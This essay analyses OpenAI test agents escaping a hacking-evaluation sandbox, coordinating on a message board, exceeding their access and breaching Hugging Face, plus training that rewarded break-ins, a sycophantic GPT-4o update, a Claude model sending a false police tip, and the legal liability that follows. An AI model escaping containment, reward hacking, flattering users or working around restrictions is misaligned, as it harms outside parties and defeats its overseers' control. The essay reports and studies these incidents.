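According to the report, the leaders responsible for the July response either did not know about the message board or did not understand what it meant. On-call staff had identified the board eight days earlier. This is an ordinary case of the problem of many hands, and one shared file on the agents' behaviour would probably have solved it.

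By 5 July, people at OpenAI had seen agents leave the sandbox, cooperate across separate tests and take control of a system that was not their target. A careful person who knew all this would have expected the agents to try to break into another organisation's system next, though they could not have known it would be Hugging Face.

Even the victim was predictable in one respect, because on 26 May agents in unrelated research had used strangers' Hugging Face accounts without permission. OpenAI says it has no evidence that this was connected with the July attack. It is unclear whether the team that noticed the forbidden internet access also noticed the use of these accounts. If it did, it could have warned Hugging Face more than six weeks before the attack.

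### Why the alarms did not stop the tests

OpenAI's report records the decision of 27 June but not the reasons for it. A likely explanation is that ExploitGym is a hacking test, so an alarm about hacking looked like a sign that the test was working. To see the danger, the person on call had to tell whether an agent was attacking its assigned target or the network around it, and then decide that an attack on the network was serious enough to interrupt colleagues' work. OpenAI has since promised to define which behaviour requires escalation and to clarify who can pause a test, which suggests that neither was clear in June.

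The July response was more thorough but had a similar weakness. The responders treated the episode as a fault in one piece of software and fixed that fault. The fix was worthwhile, but the agents had spent weeks looking for ways out, so it was reasonable to guess that they would look for another.

OpenAI also had a better monitoring system that it did not use in the July tests. Models of this kind write out their reasoning, known as chain of thought, before they act, and the system checks this reasoning for signs of misconduct. It covered many of OpenAI's large training runs and most of its employees' use of coding agents. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said it did not cover the July tests because the company had underestimated what the model could do, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

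That explanation is candid but a poor excuse. ExploitGym measures how good a model is at hacking. A developer running the test does not yet know how good the model is, so it should not rely on a guess when deciding how closely to watch it.

A fairly simple monitor could have caught the agents, because they wrote openly about what they were doing. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a post that accompanied the technical report, quotes one agent that noted the attack on Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and another that called the others' conduct "clearly unethical" and declined to join in. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it had in place by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be a little optimistic, because OpenAI had improved its monitors during the investigation,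 when it knew what to look for. Even so, the company already had the basic monitoring tool in July and was running it elsewhere.

The missing safeguards also mattered. After the incident, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to attack surrounding systems could fall by a factor of more than 100 when it ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses. The test required turning off the hacking filters, because testers learn little about a model's hacking skill if it refuses to hack. It is less clear that the test also required omitting the ordinary instructions that keep an agent within bounds. OpenAI has not published the instructions it gave the agents, so outsiders cannot judge what the agents were told about the limits of the test.

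### When training rewards a break-in

OpenAI's investigators reviewed the research model's training and found that it had sometimes earned rewards for exploiting its surroundings. In one case, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It broke into where the original was stored, copied it and received a high score. In another, an agent had to set the time on a social media post but had no tool for doing so. It gave itself full control of the computer, changed the time that way and earned a reward for this too.

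In one of the training runs that produced the research model, attempts to probe the surrounding systems became more common as training went on. Messages in which agents shared data they were not supposed to share also increased sharply.

Impossible tasks made matters worse. ExploitGym had warned that some of its tasks might have no solution, and no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore more than 40 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents with more time to reason were also more likely to find the message board, and OpenAI had given some agents far more reasoning time than its customers can buy.

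OpenAI discovered most of this after the break-in, by searching the records of millions of past runs, so it can truthfully say that nobody knew in early July how far training had encouraged the habit. Whether OpenAI was to blame for not knowing depends on whether someone should have searched sooner. The records existed, OpenAI had software that could read them, and its researchers had published on reward hacking a decade earlier. Holly Smith's doctor, who injured a patient because he had not read a journal, was in a comparable position, though he had much less to read.

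The company has a partial defence. It says that at the scale of its training it cannot make sure every task works as intended, and that a clever shortcut is sometimes just what a user wants. This defence is stronger when an agent finds an answer on a public website than when it takes control of a computer it was only supposed to use.

The finding also weakens the case for a responsibility gap. Sparrow excused programmers whose machine made choices they had neither predicted nor encouraged. OpenAI unintentionally encouraged this behaviour through a scoring process that it designed and could inspect.

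### "Could have" and "should have"

In a technical report published on 26 August, OpenAI conceded that, with hindsight, some early signals it missed "could have triggered an earlier response". It went further in the accompanying post, published the same day, and wrote that they "should have".

The difference between "could have" and "should have" matters for blame. "Could have" means only that an earlier response was possible, while "should have" is an admission that the company failed to do what it ought to have done. The post also says that the incident "should never have occurred". Most news reports quoted the weaker version. OpenAI may not have intended any difference, but a company that expects lawsuits has reason to prefer "could".

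Both texts appeal to hindsight, which fits some of the facts better than others. Nobody in June could have known that the agents would end up in Hugging Face's servers, but the team could already see in May that agents were using the internet without permission.

### Was the attack unprecedented?

In its first statement, OpenAI called the break-in "an unprecedented cyber incident". Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, also used the word "unprecedented", according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, described it as the first cyberattack that AI had conceived, designed and carried out. One of the outside investigators titled a post *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

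Others saw less novelty in the attack. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack unprecedented. But we've been here before* (2026) disputed the word "unprecedented". Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026), published the day after OpenAI's announcement, argued that expert assessments and earlier test results had already led the research institute to expect that models could carry out such an attack. Hugging Face itself had written on 16 July that the intrusion matched a scenario the industry had been forecasting. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* pointed out that on 20 July OpenAI had described a separate case in which it paused a pre-release model that had escaped a sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

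These views conflict less than they seem to. Epoch AI argues that the models were good enough at hacking to do this, and treats their choice to do it, merely to cheat on a test, as a separate and very important matter. Someone who had read every published test result in June could have predicted that the models would be capable of the break-in and still been surprised that they chose to do it.

Unlike that reader, OpenAI's staff had already seen agents leave a sandbox and take over an internal system to get through their tasks. The attack on Hugging Face was the first of its kind that the public knew about, but inside OpenAI it was a larger version of something that had been going on since May. "Unprecedented" fairly describes the public record, but it is weak evidence about what OpenAI could have foreseen, because the company had precedents in its own logs.

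The specific flaws that the agents exploited were new, and OpenAI emphasises this in its statements. *AI vendors can't be trusted to secure their systems* quotes a TechCrunch article that instead blames OpenAI for configuring its test environment badly. OpenAI's responsibility does not depend much on which account is right. Its designers knew that software contains undiscovered flaws, and they were testing machines built to discover them, so they could have planned for the sandbox to fail.

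Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI security at Meta, gave OpenAI a stronger defence. He told Scientific American that the testing was "totally normal" and that what had changed was the models' capability. The same routine had been safe for years, which helps explain why sensible people let the tests run. But the alarms weaken this excuse, because after 27 June OpenAI had evidence that the routine no longer worked with this model.

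Within weeks of the Hugging Face incident, Meta, like Anthropic, disclosed that its models had hacked real systems during testing. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results.

### What OpenAI changed

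OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that uses rewards, on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also attributes the slowdown to preliminary evidence that Astra, an upcoming model, might reach the company's highest threshold for cybersecurity risk. On 26 August, OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

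The biggest change is that OpenAI now requires monitoring for reinforcement learning on every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitoring is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying activity. According to The Next Web, it takes roughly 20% more computing power. That is expensive at OpenAI's scale, which may help to explain why nobody had imposed the requirement earlier.

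For the most severe alarms, staff must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On 27 June the test continued because nobody thought there was sufficient reason to stop it. The new rule seems the most valuable of the changes because it does not depend on the person on call guessing correctly what an agent is doing.

OpenAI also tightened the isolation of its sandboxes and began training models to stop or ask for help when a task is broken or impossible, which addresses one of the causes its investigators found. Another cause was the agents' willingness to take orders from one another, and the company is building exercises that teach models to distrust such instructions.

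In August, OpenAI was still working on a system to end a test automatically if the staff it had alerted did not respond. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company also insisted that the new rules were part of a general tightening as models improve, not simply a reaction to the break-in.

### What the report left out

Forlini noticed that OpenAI's report omits the prompt, the written instructions its researchers gave the agents. OpenAI did not answer her question about it. She also found the report less technical than Hugging Face's account, which includes code and evidence from its systems, and objected that it left out the agents' actual messages. That complaint is only partly justified, because the accompanying post quotes some of them.

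More seriously, the report names no decision-maker and does not explain what the staff on call were thinking on 27 June or what became of the May team's observation. Outsiders can tell that the company failed to act, but without this information they can't tell whether somebody was careless, overworked or overruled. OpenAI said it was still reviewing how it had handled the early signals.

Everything the public knows about who at OpenAI saw what, and when, still comes from OpenAI. The outside investigators, METR and Redwood, could not fill this gap because OpenAI had asked them to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July, which starts after the first two alarms and ends before OpenAI noticed the break-in. They received about 1,300 agent transcripts with the raw reasoning, which METR praised as an excellent precedent. This unusual access led to the correction about the agents' motive.

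METR has since called for independent experts to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with permission to run the models and analyse the training data. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that Delangue wants a law requiring companies to publish what their engineers asked for and what the agents did. It adds that Europe's existing reporting duties may not cover a model that was never on the market. California has sued OpenAI, alleging among other things that it withheld details of more than 80 incidents (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

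OpenAI deserves some credit for what it did publish. The evidence that training had rewarded break-ins was in its own files, where no outsider could have found it. The company also told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection, and the public the next day.

### A flattering chatbot and a false tip

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Users complained almost at once, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. In a post the following week, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, it admitted that some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company had no specific test for flattery, and it had gone ahead because its measurements and a trial with users looked good.

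In July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The tip was marked as spam. Anthropic disclosed the case on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, a review of unintended actions Claude had taken on real websites. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the effects minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The police called the roughly two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip unacceptable.

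| Case | Who noticed | How quickly | When the public heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Users | Within days | Within days |
| Hugging Face break-in | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Within days; OpenAI took about a week | 16 July, and 21 July for OpenAI's role |
| False police tip | Anthropic | About two months | 9 October |

In both OpenAI cases, people inside the company sensed a problem early, but the company carried on because it saw no reason to stop in what it was measuring. The second failure is harder to excuse because the team in May 2026 had seen agents break a rule, while the GPT-4o testers had only an impression that something was wrong.

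How quickly each harm was discovered seems to have depended mainly on who could see it. Millions of people were using GPT-4o and could compare its answers with those from the previous week. Hugging Face had security staff and a log full of strange activity. The Philadelphia police had one odd message on a website that presumably gets many of them, and had no way of knowing that an AI company's model had written it.

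## California's lawsuit against OpenAI and the law of unforeseen harm

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in and similar incidents. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company created a public nuisance and broke the state's Unfair Competition Law. The state has yet to prove these allegations.

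Much of the dispute is about whether OpenAI could have foreseen the break-in. OpenAI called it unprecedented, but the state calls it "entirely foreseeable", arguing that OpenAI was testing models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

### What the state alleges

The complaint's account of the break-in mostly follows what OpenAI has published, but adds accusations about what the company had promised. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public its experiments were strictly controlled, while it removed safeguards from the models and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. According to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), the state also alleges that OpenAI lacked the continuous monitoring required by its own Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities.

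According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That number is hard to interpret because an agent that opens a forbidden web page and one that takes over a server might both count, and the state says OpenAI refused to give the details that would distinguish such cases. The state alleges that the company answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages.

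At least one allegation in the complaint conflicts with OpenAI's August report. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. The report says OpenAI's own staff found the stolen credentials and called Hugging Face. A court may have to decide which account is right, because OpenAI would look more careful if it found its own mistake than if it heard of it from the victim.

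### Nuisance, unfair competition and the remedies

Governments have long used public nuisance claims against blocked roads and polluted rivers. In California, a public nuisance is a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right shared by the whole community. More recently, governments have brought these claims over dangerous products, with mixed results. In 2017 a California appeal court upheld a ruling against three companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was hazardous. The companies later settled for $305 million. In 2021 Oklahoma's supreme court overturned a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids, ruling that nuisance law did not cover the marketing of a lawful product.

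OpenAI did not sell the research model that did most of the hacking, so the alleged nuisance is the testing itself. That is closer to the older nuisance cases, in which a factory's fumes drifted over its neighbours. The state will find it harder to show interference with a right shared by the public. Hugging Face's servers are private property, so Bonta has to argue that unsafe testing threatens everyone who depends on connected computers. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026) lists power grids, hospital systems and financial institutions among the state's concerns, but most of that harm has not happened.

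The Unfair Competition Law bars business practices that are unlawful, unfair or deceptive. It suits this kind of case because the attorney general does not have to identify an injured customer. The penalty is $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants, OpenAI Group PBC and the OpenAI Foundation, so the total depends on what a court counts as a violation. If it counted 80 losses of control, each defendant would owe $200,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. If it counted each of the roughly 17,600 actions in the attack on Hugging Face, each would owe $44 million. There can be even more violations when each deceptive statement counts as one. In 2022 a California appeal court upheld penalties of $302 million against Johnson & Johnson, calculated from the number of misleading communications about its pelvic mesh implants.

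The state also wants a court to order changes to how OpenAI works and make the company give up profits from practices the state calls risky (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). It isn't clear which profits those would be, since OpenAI never sold the research model. Barmann reported that the suit seeks monetary damages, but the complaint's title lists only abatement (removal of the nuisance), an injunction, civil penalties and other equitable relief. Penalties would go to public funds, so a victory would not compensate Hugging Face.

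OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened. By early December 2026, there were no reports of a ruling or a settlement.

The case might be most useful for the evidence it could produce. If the case survives OpenAI's early objections, the state can demand documents and question employees under oath. It could then seek details missing from OpenAI's account, including the prompt and the reasons staff let the test continue on 27 June.

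### The nonprofits and the senators

A small legal nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued over the break-in before Bonta did, filing in San Francisco on 29 September. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that LASST seeks injunctions and legal fees but no damages. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, said it sued because Hugging Face, the obvious plaintiff, was doing nothing, for what he called "structural reasons".

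LASST was not hacked, so it has to show some other injury of its own. It says in its complaint that its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators and the public about the incident. There is precedent for this kind of claim. In 2023, California's supreme court allowed a doctors' association to sue an insurer under the same law based on diverted staff time.

LASST argues that OpenAI's conduct was "unlawful" because it broke California's computer crime statute, which forbids knowingly accessing someone else's computers without permission. The knowledge requirement is a difficulty for this argument because nobody has shown that any employee knew at the time that the agents were inside Hugging Face. Lotz (2026) reports in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* that LASST accuses the company's employees or officers of either actual knowledge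 or "willful blindness", which usually means that someone strongly suspected the truth and took steps to avoid confirming it. The on-call staff who let the test continue seem to have misread an alarm rather than avoided confirming a suspicion.

LASST also relies on a California law in force since January 2026. Under this law, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly caused harm can no longer argue in their defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". This removes the simplest legal version of the responsibility gap for civil cases in California. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability, so OpenAI could argue that no careful developer would have expected its agents to act as they did.

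OpenAI calls LASST's suit "completely without merit". Even if LASST wins, the injunction it seeks might change little. One requested order would forbid OpenAI from "knowingly" accessing other people's computers, directly or through agents, and OpenAI would say it had never done so knowingly. An order to monitor every test, or to stop one when an alarm sounds, would be easier to enforce.

In November, Public Citizen and three other groups brought a broader case against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, with Whitmer among their lawyers. Their complaint, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), quotes the companies' warnings at length. It cites Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate that there is a roughly 25% chance AI's future goes "really, really badly". It also lists smaller incidents, such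 as agents getting into an Australian government healthcare database and trying to hack a university's digital library.

The smaller incidents are better evidence of foreseeability than an estimated 25% chance of disaster, because developers can't use that estimate to choose a specific precaution. Once an agent has entered a stranger's database, developers have a fairly clear idea of what the next one might do.

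At the end of September, several US senators from both parties also called for new civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Florida, which had sued OpenAI in June, asked a court that week to block the company from developing models without independent oversight.

### What a negligence claim would need

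None of the three California suits is an ordinary negligence claim, which is how injured people in the United States usually get compensation. If Hugging Face brought one, it would have to prove four things.

1. **Duty.** OpenAI must have owed Hugging Face reasonable care. California courts start from the rule that everyone owes this to people their actions might injure, and make exceptions for policy reasons. A company running hacking agents near the open internet would struggle to qualify for one.
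2. **Breach.** OpenAI must have been less careful than a reasonable developer. Hugging Face could point out that OpenAI was already monitoring agents' reasoning in other work but not in the July tests.
3. **Causation.** Better care must have been likely to prevent the harm. OpenAI's own estimate that its later monitoring would have caught the agents in time would be damaging evidence.
4. **Damage.** Hugging Face must have suffered a loss that the law compensates. This could be the hardest step. In 2019 California's supreme court refused to let businesses near a huge gas leak recover lost income through negligence when they had suffered no injury or property damage. Hugging Face's known costs were largely staff time. It might do better under the computer crime statute, which lets an owner claim the cost of checking whether an intruder altered its systems.

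A court could also reduce the award for Hugging Face's own carelessness in running a vulnerable server.

Foreseeability matters at several of these steps. Judges consider it when deciding whether to make an exception to the general duty. Jurors consider it when deciding whether someone was careless, since nobody can guard against a danger they had no reason to expect. It also limits which consequences a careless person has to pay for.

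Two British cases show where that limit falls. In *Wagon Mound* (1961), a ship's crew carelessly let oil leak into Sydney Harbour, and the oil later caught fire, destroying a wharf. The court accepted that nobody could reasonably have expected the oil to burn on water, so the ship's operators did not have to pay for the fire. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen in Edinburgh left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole, and a boy was badly burned when a lamp fell in and exploded. The boy won because burns from a paraffin lamp were foreseeable, even though the explosion was not.

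Similarly, American courts mostly ask whether the harm came from the risks that made the conduct careless. Under that test, it would be enough for Hugging Face to show that OpenAI could have predicted that its agents, left unwatched, might break into another company's computers, even if it could not have predicted the particular flaws they used.

Pusateri's remark that every major lab faces the same problem would carry some weight with a jury, because common practice is evidence, though not conclusive evidence, of what reasonable people do. In 1932 the American judge Learned Hand considered two tugboats that had lost their barges in a storm. Their crews had missed the weather warnings because the tugs had no working radios. Few tug companies supplied radios at the time, but Hand still found the tugs unseaworthy, observing that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution.

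### Hand's formula

Fifteen years later Hand wrote down a rule for deciding how much care is enough. The case, *United States v. Carroll Towing*, concerned a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor while the man in charge of it was ashore. Hand reasoned that leaving out a precaution is negligent if

*B* < *P* × *L*

*B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* is the probability of harm without it, and *L* is the size of the loss.

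Suppose a developer could completely isolate its test network for $2 million. Without isolation, agents have a 5% chance of escaping and causing $100 million of damage. The expected loss is 0.05 × $100 million, or $5 million. Since isolation costs less than that, a developer that skips it is negligent.

Precautions rarely remove a danger altogether, so each one should be judged by how much of the risk it removes. If the $2 million precaution only reduced the chance of escape from 5% to 4%, it would prevent an expected loss of $1 million, and omitting it would not be negligent. With these numbers, the precaution has to cut the chance by at least two percentage points to pay for itself.

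The arithmetic is easy in this example because the 5% is given. Nobody has a reliable figure for the chance that a new model will break out of a test. Even the forecasts by Jones and colleagues were mostly accurate only to within a factor of ten. A developer that estimated the chance at 1% with that margin of error would have to consider everything from 0.1% to 10%. The expected loss would be anywhere from $100,000 to $10 million, so the same $2 million precaution could look excessive or clearly necessary. In a lawsuit, each side would hire an expert to argue for the end of the range that helped its case.

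Jurors seldom work through Hand's formula. They are more likely to ask whether the company ignored a warning or skipped a step it took elsewhere, and there is fairly good evidence about OpenAI on both questions. The formula is most useful when a danger has occurred often enough for someone to count the cases, so it is least useful for a new kind of model.

A different problem arises when the loss exceeds everything the company owns. Suppose a developer with $20 billion in assets has a 0.1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected loss to society is $1 billion, so by Hand's rule the developer ought to buy a $200 million safeguard that removes the risk. But the developer can't pay more than its $20 billion, so its own expected loss is only $20 million, a tenth of what the safeguard costs. A court would easily find the developer negligent after the disaster, but the threat of that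 finding gives it little reason to buy the safeguard beforehand.

### Strict liability for dangerous activities

Some activities stay dangerous no matter how careful people are. Keith Porcaro, who teaches at Duke Law School, gives the example of dynamite, which can throw debris somewhere unexpected even when the blasting crew does everything right. American courts hold people who carry out such activities strictly liable. In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026) argues that courts or legislatures should apply strict liability to advanced AI too.

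Judges usually take the test from the Restatements, influential summaries of American law by a private body of lawyers, the American Law Institute. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1977) sets out six considerations:

- how high the risk of harm is;
- how serious the harm is likely to be;
- whether reasonable care could remove the risk;
- whether the activity is common;
- whether it is suited to the place where it happens;
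- whether its value to the community outweighs the danger.

The *Restatement (Third)* reduces these to two requirements. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common use. Under strict liability, then, the claimant need not show that a careful developer would have prevented the accident, but the activity's general danger must still be foreseeable.

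Porcaro mainly argues that developers' own descriptions of their models fit the test, because they describe models that are increasingly good at finding security flaws and guardrails that are imperfect. Strict liability would also spare juries from working out what reasonable care means in a field that changes every few months. Porcaro suggests that the company hosting a model and whoever uses it might be jointly and severally liable, so that a victim could collect the full amount from either.

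The law professor Gabriel Weil made a more detailed case in "Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence" (2024). Weil argues that negligence law is too narrow for this purpose. A claimant has to identify a precaution the developer should have taken, but for some of the worst dangers nobody yet knows of one that works. The only careful choice might be to postpone the training run, but courts seldom find a whole activity negligent. A developer that expected to pay for all the harm it caused would itself have to consider postponing.

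There are good arguments against applying the doctrine. Porcaro admits that it traditionally covers physical harm, whereas the known AI break-ins have mostly involved data and staff time. More than a billion people use AI, and such common use also weighs against applying the doctrine. But whether the activity is common depends on how a court describes it. Asking a chatbot for a recipe is common, but very few organisations run hundreds of hacking agents with their safeguards off.

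A more awkward objection to strict liability comes from *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), in which a federal appeals court refused to apply it to a company that had shipped a toxic chemical by rail through the Chicago area. Judge Richard Posner reasoned that such leaks result from carelessness in handling tank cars, so negligence law can deal with them. The Hugging Face break-in looks similar. Stronger evidence that ordinary monitoring would have stopped the agents makes it harder to argue that reasonable care could not have removed the risk. Strict liability seems better suited to accidents in which a model does something terrible even though its developer ran every sensible test.

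Critics also worry that strict liability would discourage useful work. A developer collects only part of the benefit from a new medicine that its model helps to find, but it would pay for all the damage, so it might hold back a model that would do more good than harm. This argument is reasonable for widely used products but less convincing for a hacking test inside the company, where the developer gets most of the immediate benefit and outsiders bear much of the risk.

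Strict liability also cannot make the company with $20 billion in assets pay more than it has, even if the company is liable for $1 trillion without proof of fault.

### Charging for disasters in advance

The usual solution to that problem is insurance. A government can require developers to carry a large policy, which gives the insurer a reason to inspect their safeguards. But the Irreplaceable Education Fund's complaint cites a November 2026 filing in which Anthropic told investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

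Weil proposes collecting the money earlier, through punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation to punish or deter. When a developer causes a smaller accident that it can afford to pay for, the court would add a charge for the catastrophe the same conduct might have caused.

Some invented numbers show how this could work. Each year a developer runs a 1% risk of an accident costing $50 million, and a 1-in-100,000 risk of one costing $1 trillion. The second risk amounts to an expected loss of $10 million a year, which nobody could ever collect after the event. The $50 million accident happens on average once in 100 years, so to recover $10 million for every year the court would have to add

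$10 million ÷ 0.01 = $1 billion

each time it happened. A large developer could pay that, and would have a strong reason to prevent even the small accidents. The method works best when the two accidents have a common cause, such as poor monitoring. If preventing small break-ins did nothing to prevent a catastrophe, the company would be spending its money in the wrong place.

The court would also have to estimate the risk, which the example puts at 1 in 100,000, and no one has a good way to do that. Hand's formula has the same problem, but here any error in the estimate would be multiplied by a trillion dollars.

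In California, a claimant seeking punitive damages must present clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud. Malice can include a conscious disregard for other people's safety, but a company is liable for punitive damages only if someone senior took part in the conduct, authorised it or knowingly disregarded the danger. The leaders of OpenAI's July response had not grasped what the on-call staff knew about the agents' message board. That failure of communication is a poor moral excuse, but it could protect the company from punitive damages.

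The US Supreme Court has also limited punitive damages. In 2003 it indicated that they should rarely reach ten times the compensation, and the $1 billion in the example is 20 times. In 2007 it ruled that a jury may not use them to punish a defendant for injuring people outside the case. Weil's charge is for injuries that have not happened, so it would probably need a new statute and perhaps a Supreme Court willing to uphold it.

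### The European directive and the unreleased model

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It replaces a directive from 1985 and expressly covers software, including AI. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

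Under the directive, individuals can claim for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property, and destroyed or corrupted data. It does not cover property or data used only for professional purposes, and companies cannot claim for their own losses. A business in Hugging Face's position could not claim under it, but a private user who lost family photographs might be able to.

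Under the development risk defence, manufacturers escape liability if the "objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" was not advanced enough to reveal the defect. The directive lets member states restrict or exclude this defence under certain conditions.

The word "objective" narrows this defence. In 1997 the EU's Court of Justice held that the standard under the old directive was the most advanced knowledge available, regardless of what the particular manufacturer knew. But the knowledge had to be accessible. If one AI company discovered a dangerous tendency and kept it secret, a rival whose model had the same defect could argue that the knowledge was inaccessible. That could weaken the claims of people injured by the rival's model.

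The defence may also weaken over time for a model that runs on the developer's own servers. Under the new directive, it depends on whether the defect could have been discovered with the scientific knowledge available at release or while the product remained within the manufacturer's control. A developer that keeps updating a hosted model would find it hard to argue that it isn't liable because nobody knew of the defect two years earlier.

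The directive applies less clearly to a model used only inside the company that developed it. A manufacturer is not liable if it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. A company that only tests a model in San Francisco has done neither in the EU, even if the model damages a computer in Lyon. However, "putting into service" includes the first use of a product in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, even if nobody has sold it. A developer whose engineers in Paris used an unreleased model to write commercial code might therefore have put it into service. No court has decided this, and a developer could argue that the drafters did not mean to include research and testing.

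A company therefore takes on strict liability to European consumers when it releases a model and exposes it to outside scrutiny, but oddly, it probably does not when it keeps a more dangerous version, with fewer safeguards, inside its American offices.

The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022 for claims that depend on fault, might have filled some of this gap. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some circumstances, presume that a developer's fault had caused what the AI did. Companies as well as individuals could have used it. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, so these claims remain subject to each country's own rules on fault.

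### Does the law reward a developer for not looking?

The lawsuits against OpenAI depend heavily on OpenAI's own records. LASST took much of its account from the technical report OpenAI published in August and from METR's investigation, which OpenAI had allowed. A lawyer at another AI company might conclude that it is safer to run fewer evaluations, keep shorter logs and write nothing down.

The traditional reply is constructive knowledge, the rule that courts treat people as knowing what reasonable care would have revealed. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), which concerned a worker dying of diseases caused by asbestos insulation, a federal appeals court held manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert in their field. They had to keep up with the science and test their products, so an insulation company could not defend itself by saying it had never investigated whether the dust was harmful.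 This rule is the legal counterpart of culpable ignorance, and it matches the judgments of people in Carro and Lagnado's experiment, who blamed a developer about as much for skipping tests as for ignoring the results.

How much protection this gives depends on the kind of claim.

| Legal route | What the developer must have known | Does ignorance help it? |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | What a careful developer would have found out | Only if careful testing would have missed the danger too |
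| California's computer crime law, as LASST uses it | That the access was happening, or a strong suspicion it avoided confirming | Often |
| Punitive damages in California | That its conduct was dangerous, usually at a senior level | Usually |
| Strict liability for dangerous activities | Nothing about the particular fault, provided the general danger was foreseeable | Rarely |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Nothing | Only if no accessible science could have revealed the defect |

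Constructive knowledge therefore works well against a developer that skips a standard test for a familiar danger. It works less well where no standard exists, because the claimant has to prove what a test would have found. With asbestos, a claimant could cite decades of medical papers and have an independent laboratory test the material. But no outsider can run an internal-only model without the company's help, and a court order cannot recover logs that nobody kept. A developer that tested thoroughly and recorded everything is therefore easier to hold liable than one that did neither, even if the second was more careless.

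Evidence from cybersecurity suggests that companies respond to this. In "How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity" (2023), Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods drew on dozens of interviews with people who respond to data breaches. They found that lawyers often take charge of an investigation to keep its findings confidential, and sometimes tell the technical experts not to write a report at all. This reduces what the company has to hand over in court, but also what its engineers can learn from the breach.

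The law already protects some efforts to learn from accidents. Courts generally won't treat a repair made after an accident as proof of earlier negligence, so OpenAI's new monitoring rules should not count against it in that way. This protection often doesn't cover the investigation that led to the repair. American aviation law also keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about a crash out of lawsuits for damages, although the underlying facts can still be used as evidence. A similar rule might suit the independent AI investigations that METR wants, but it would have to preserve victims' access to the logs so that developers couldn't use the rule to hide them.

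Under the new European directive, a court can order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has made a plausible case. If the manufacturer fails to do so, the court presumes that the product was defective. A developer without records may find that presumption hard to rebut. American judges can penalise a company for destroying evidence it had a duty to keep, but this power is of little use when the company never created the evidence.

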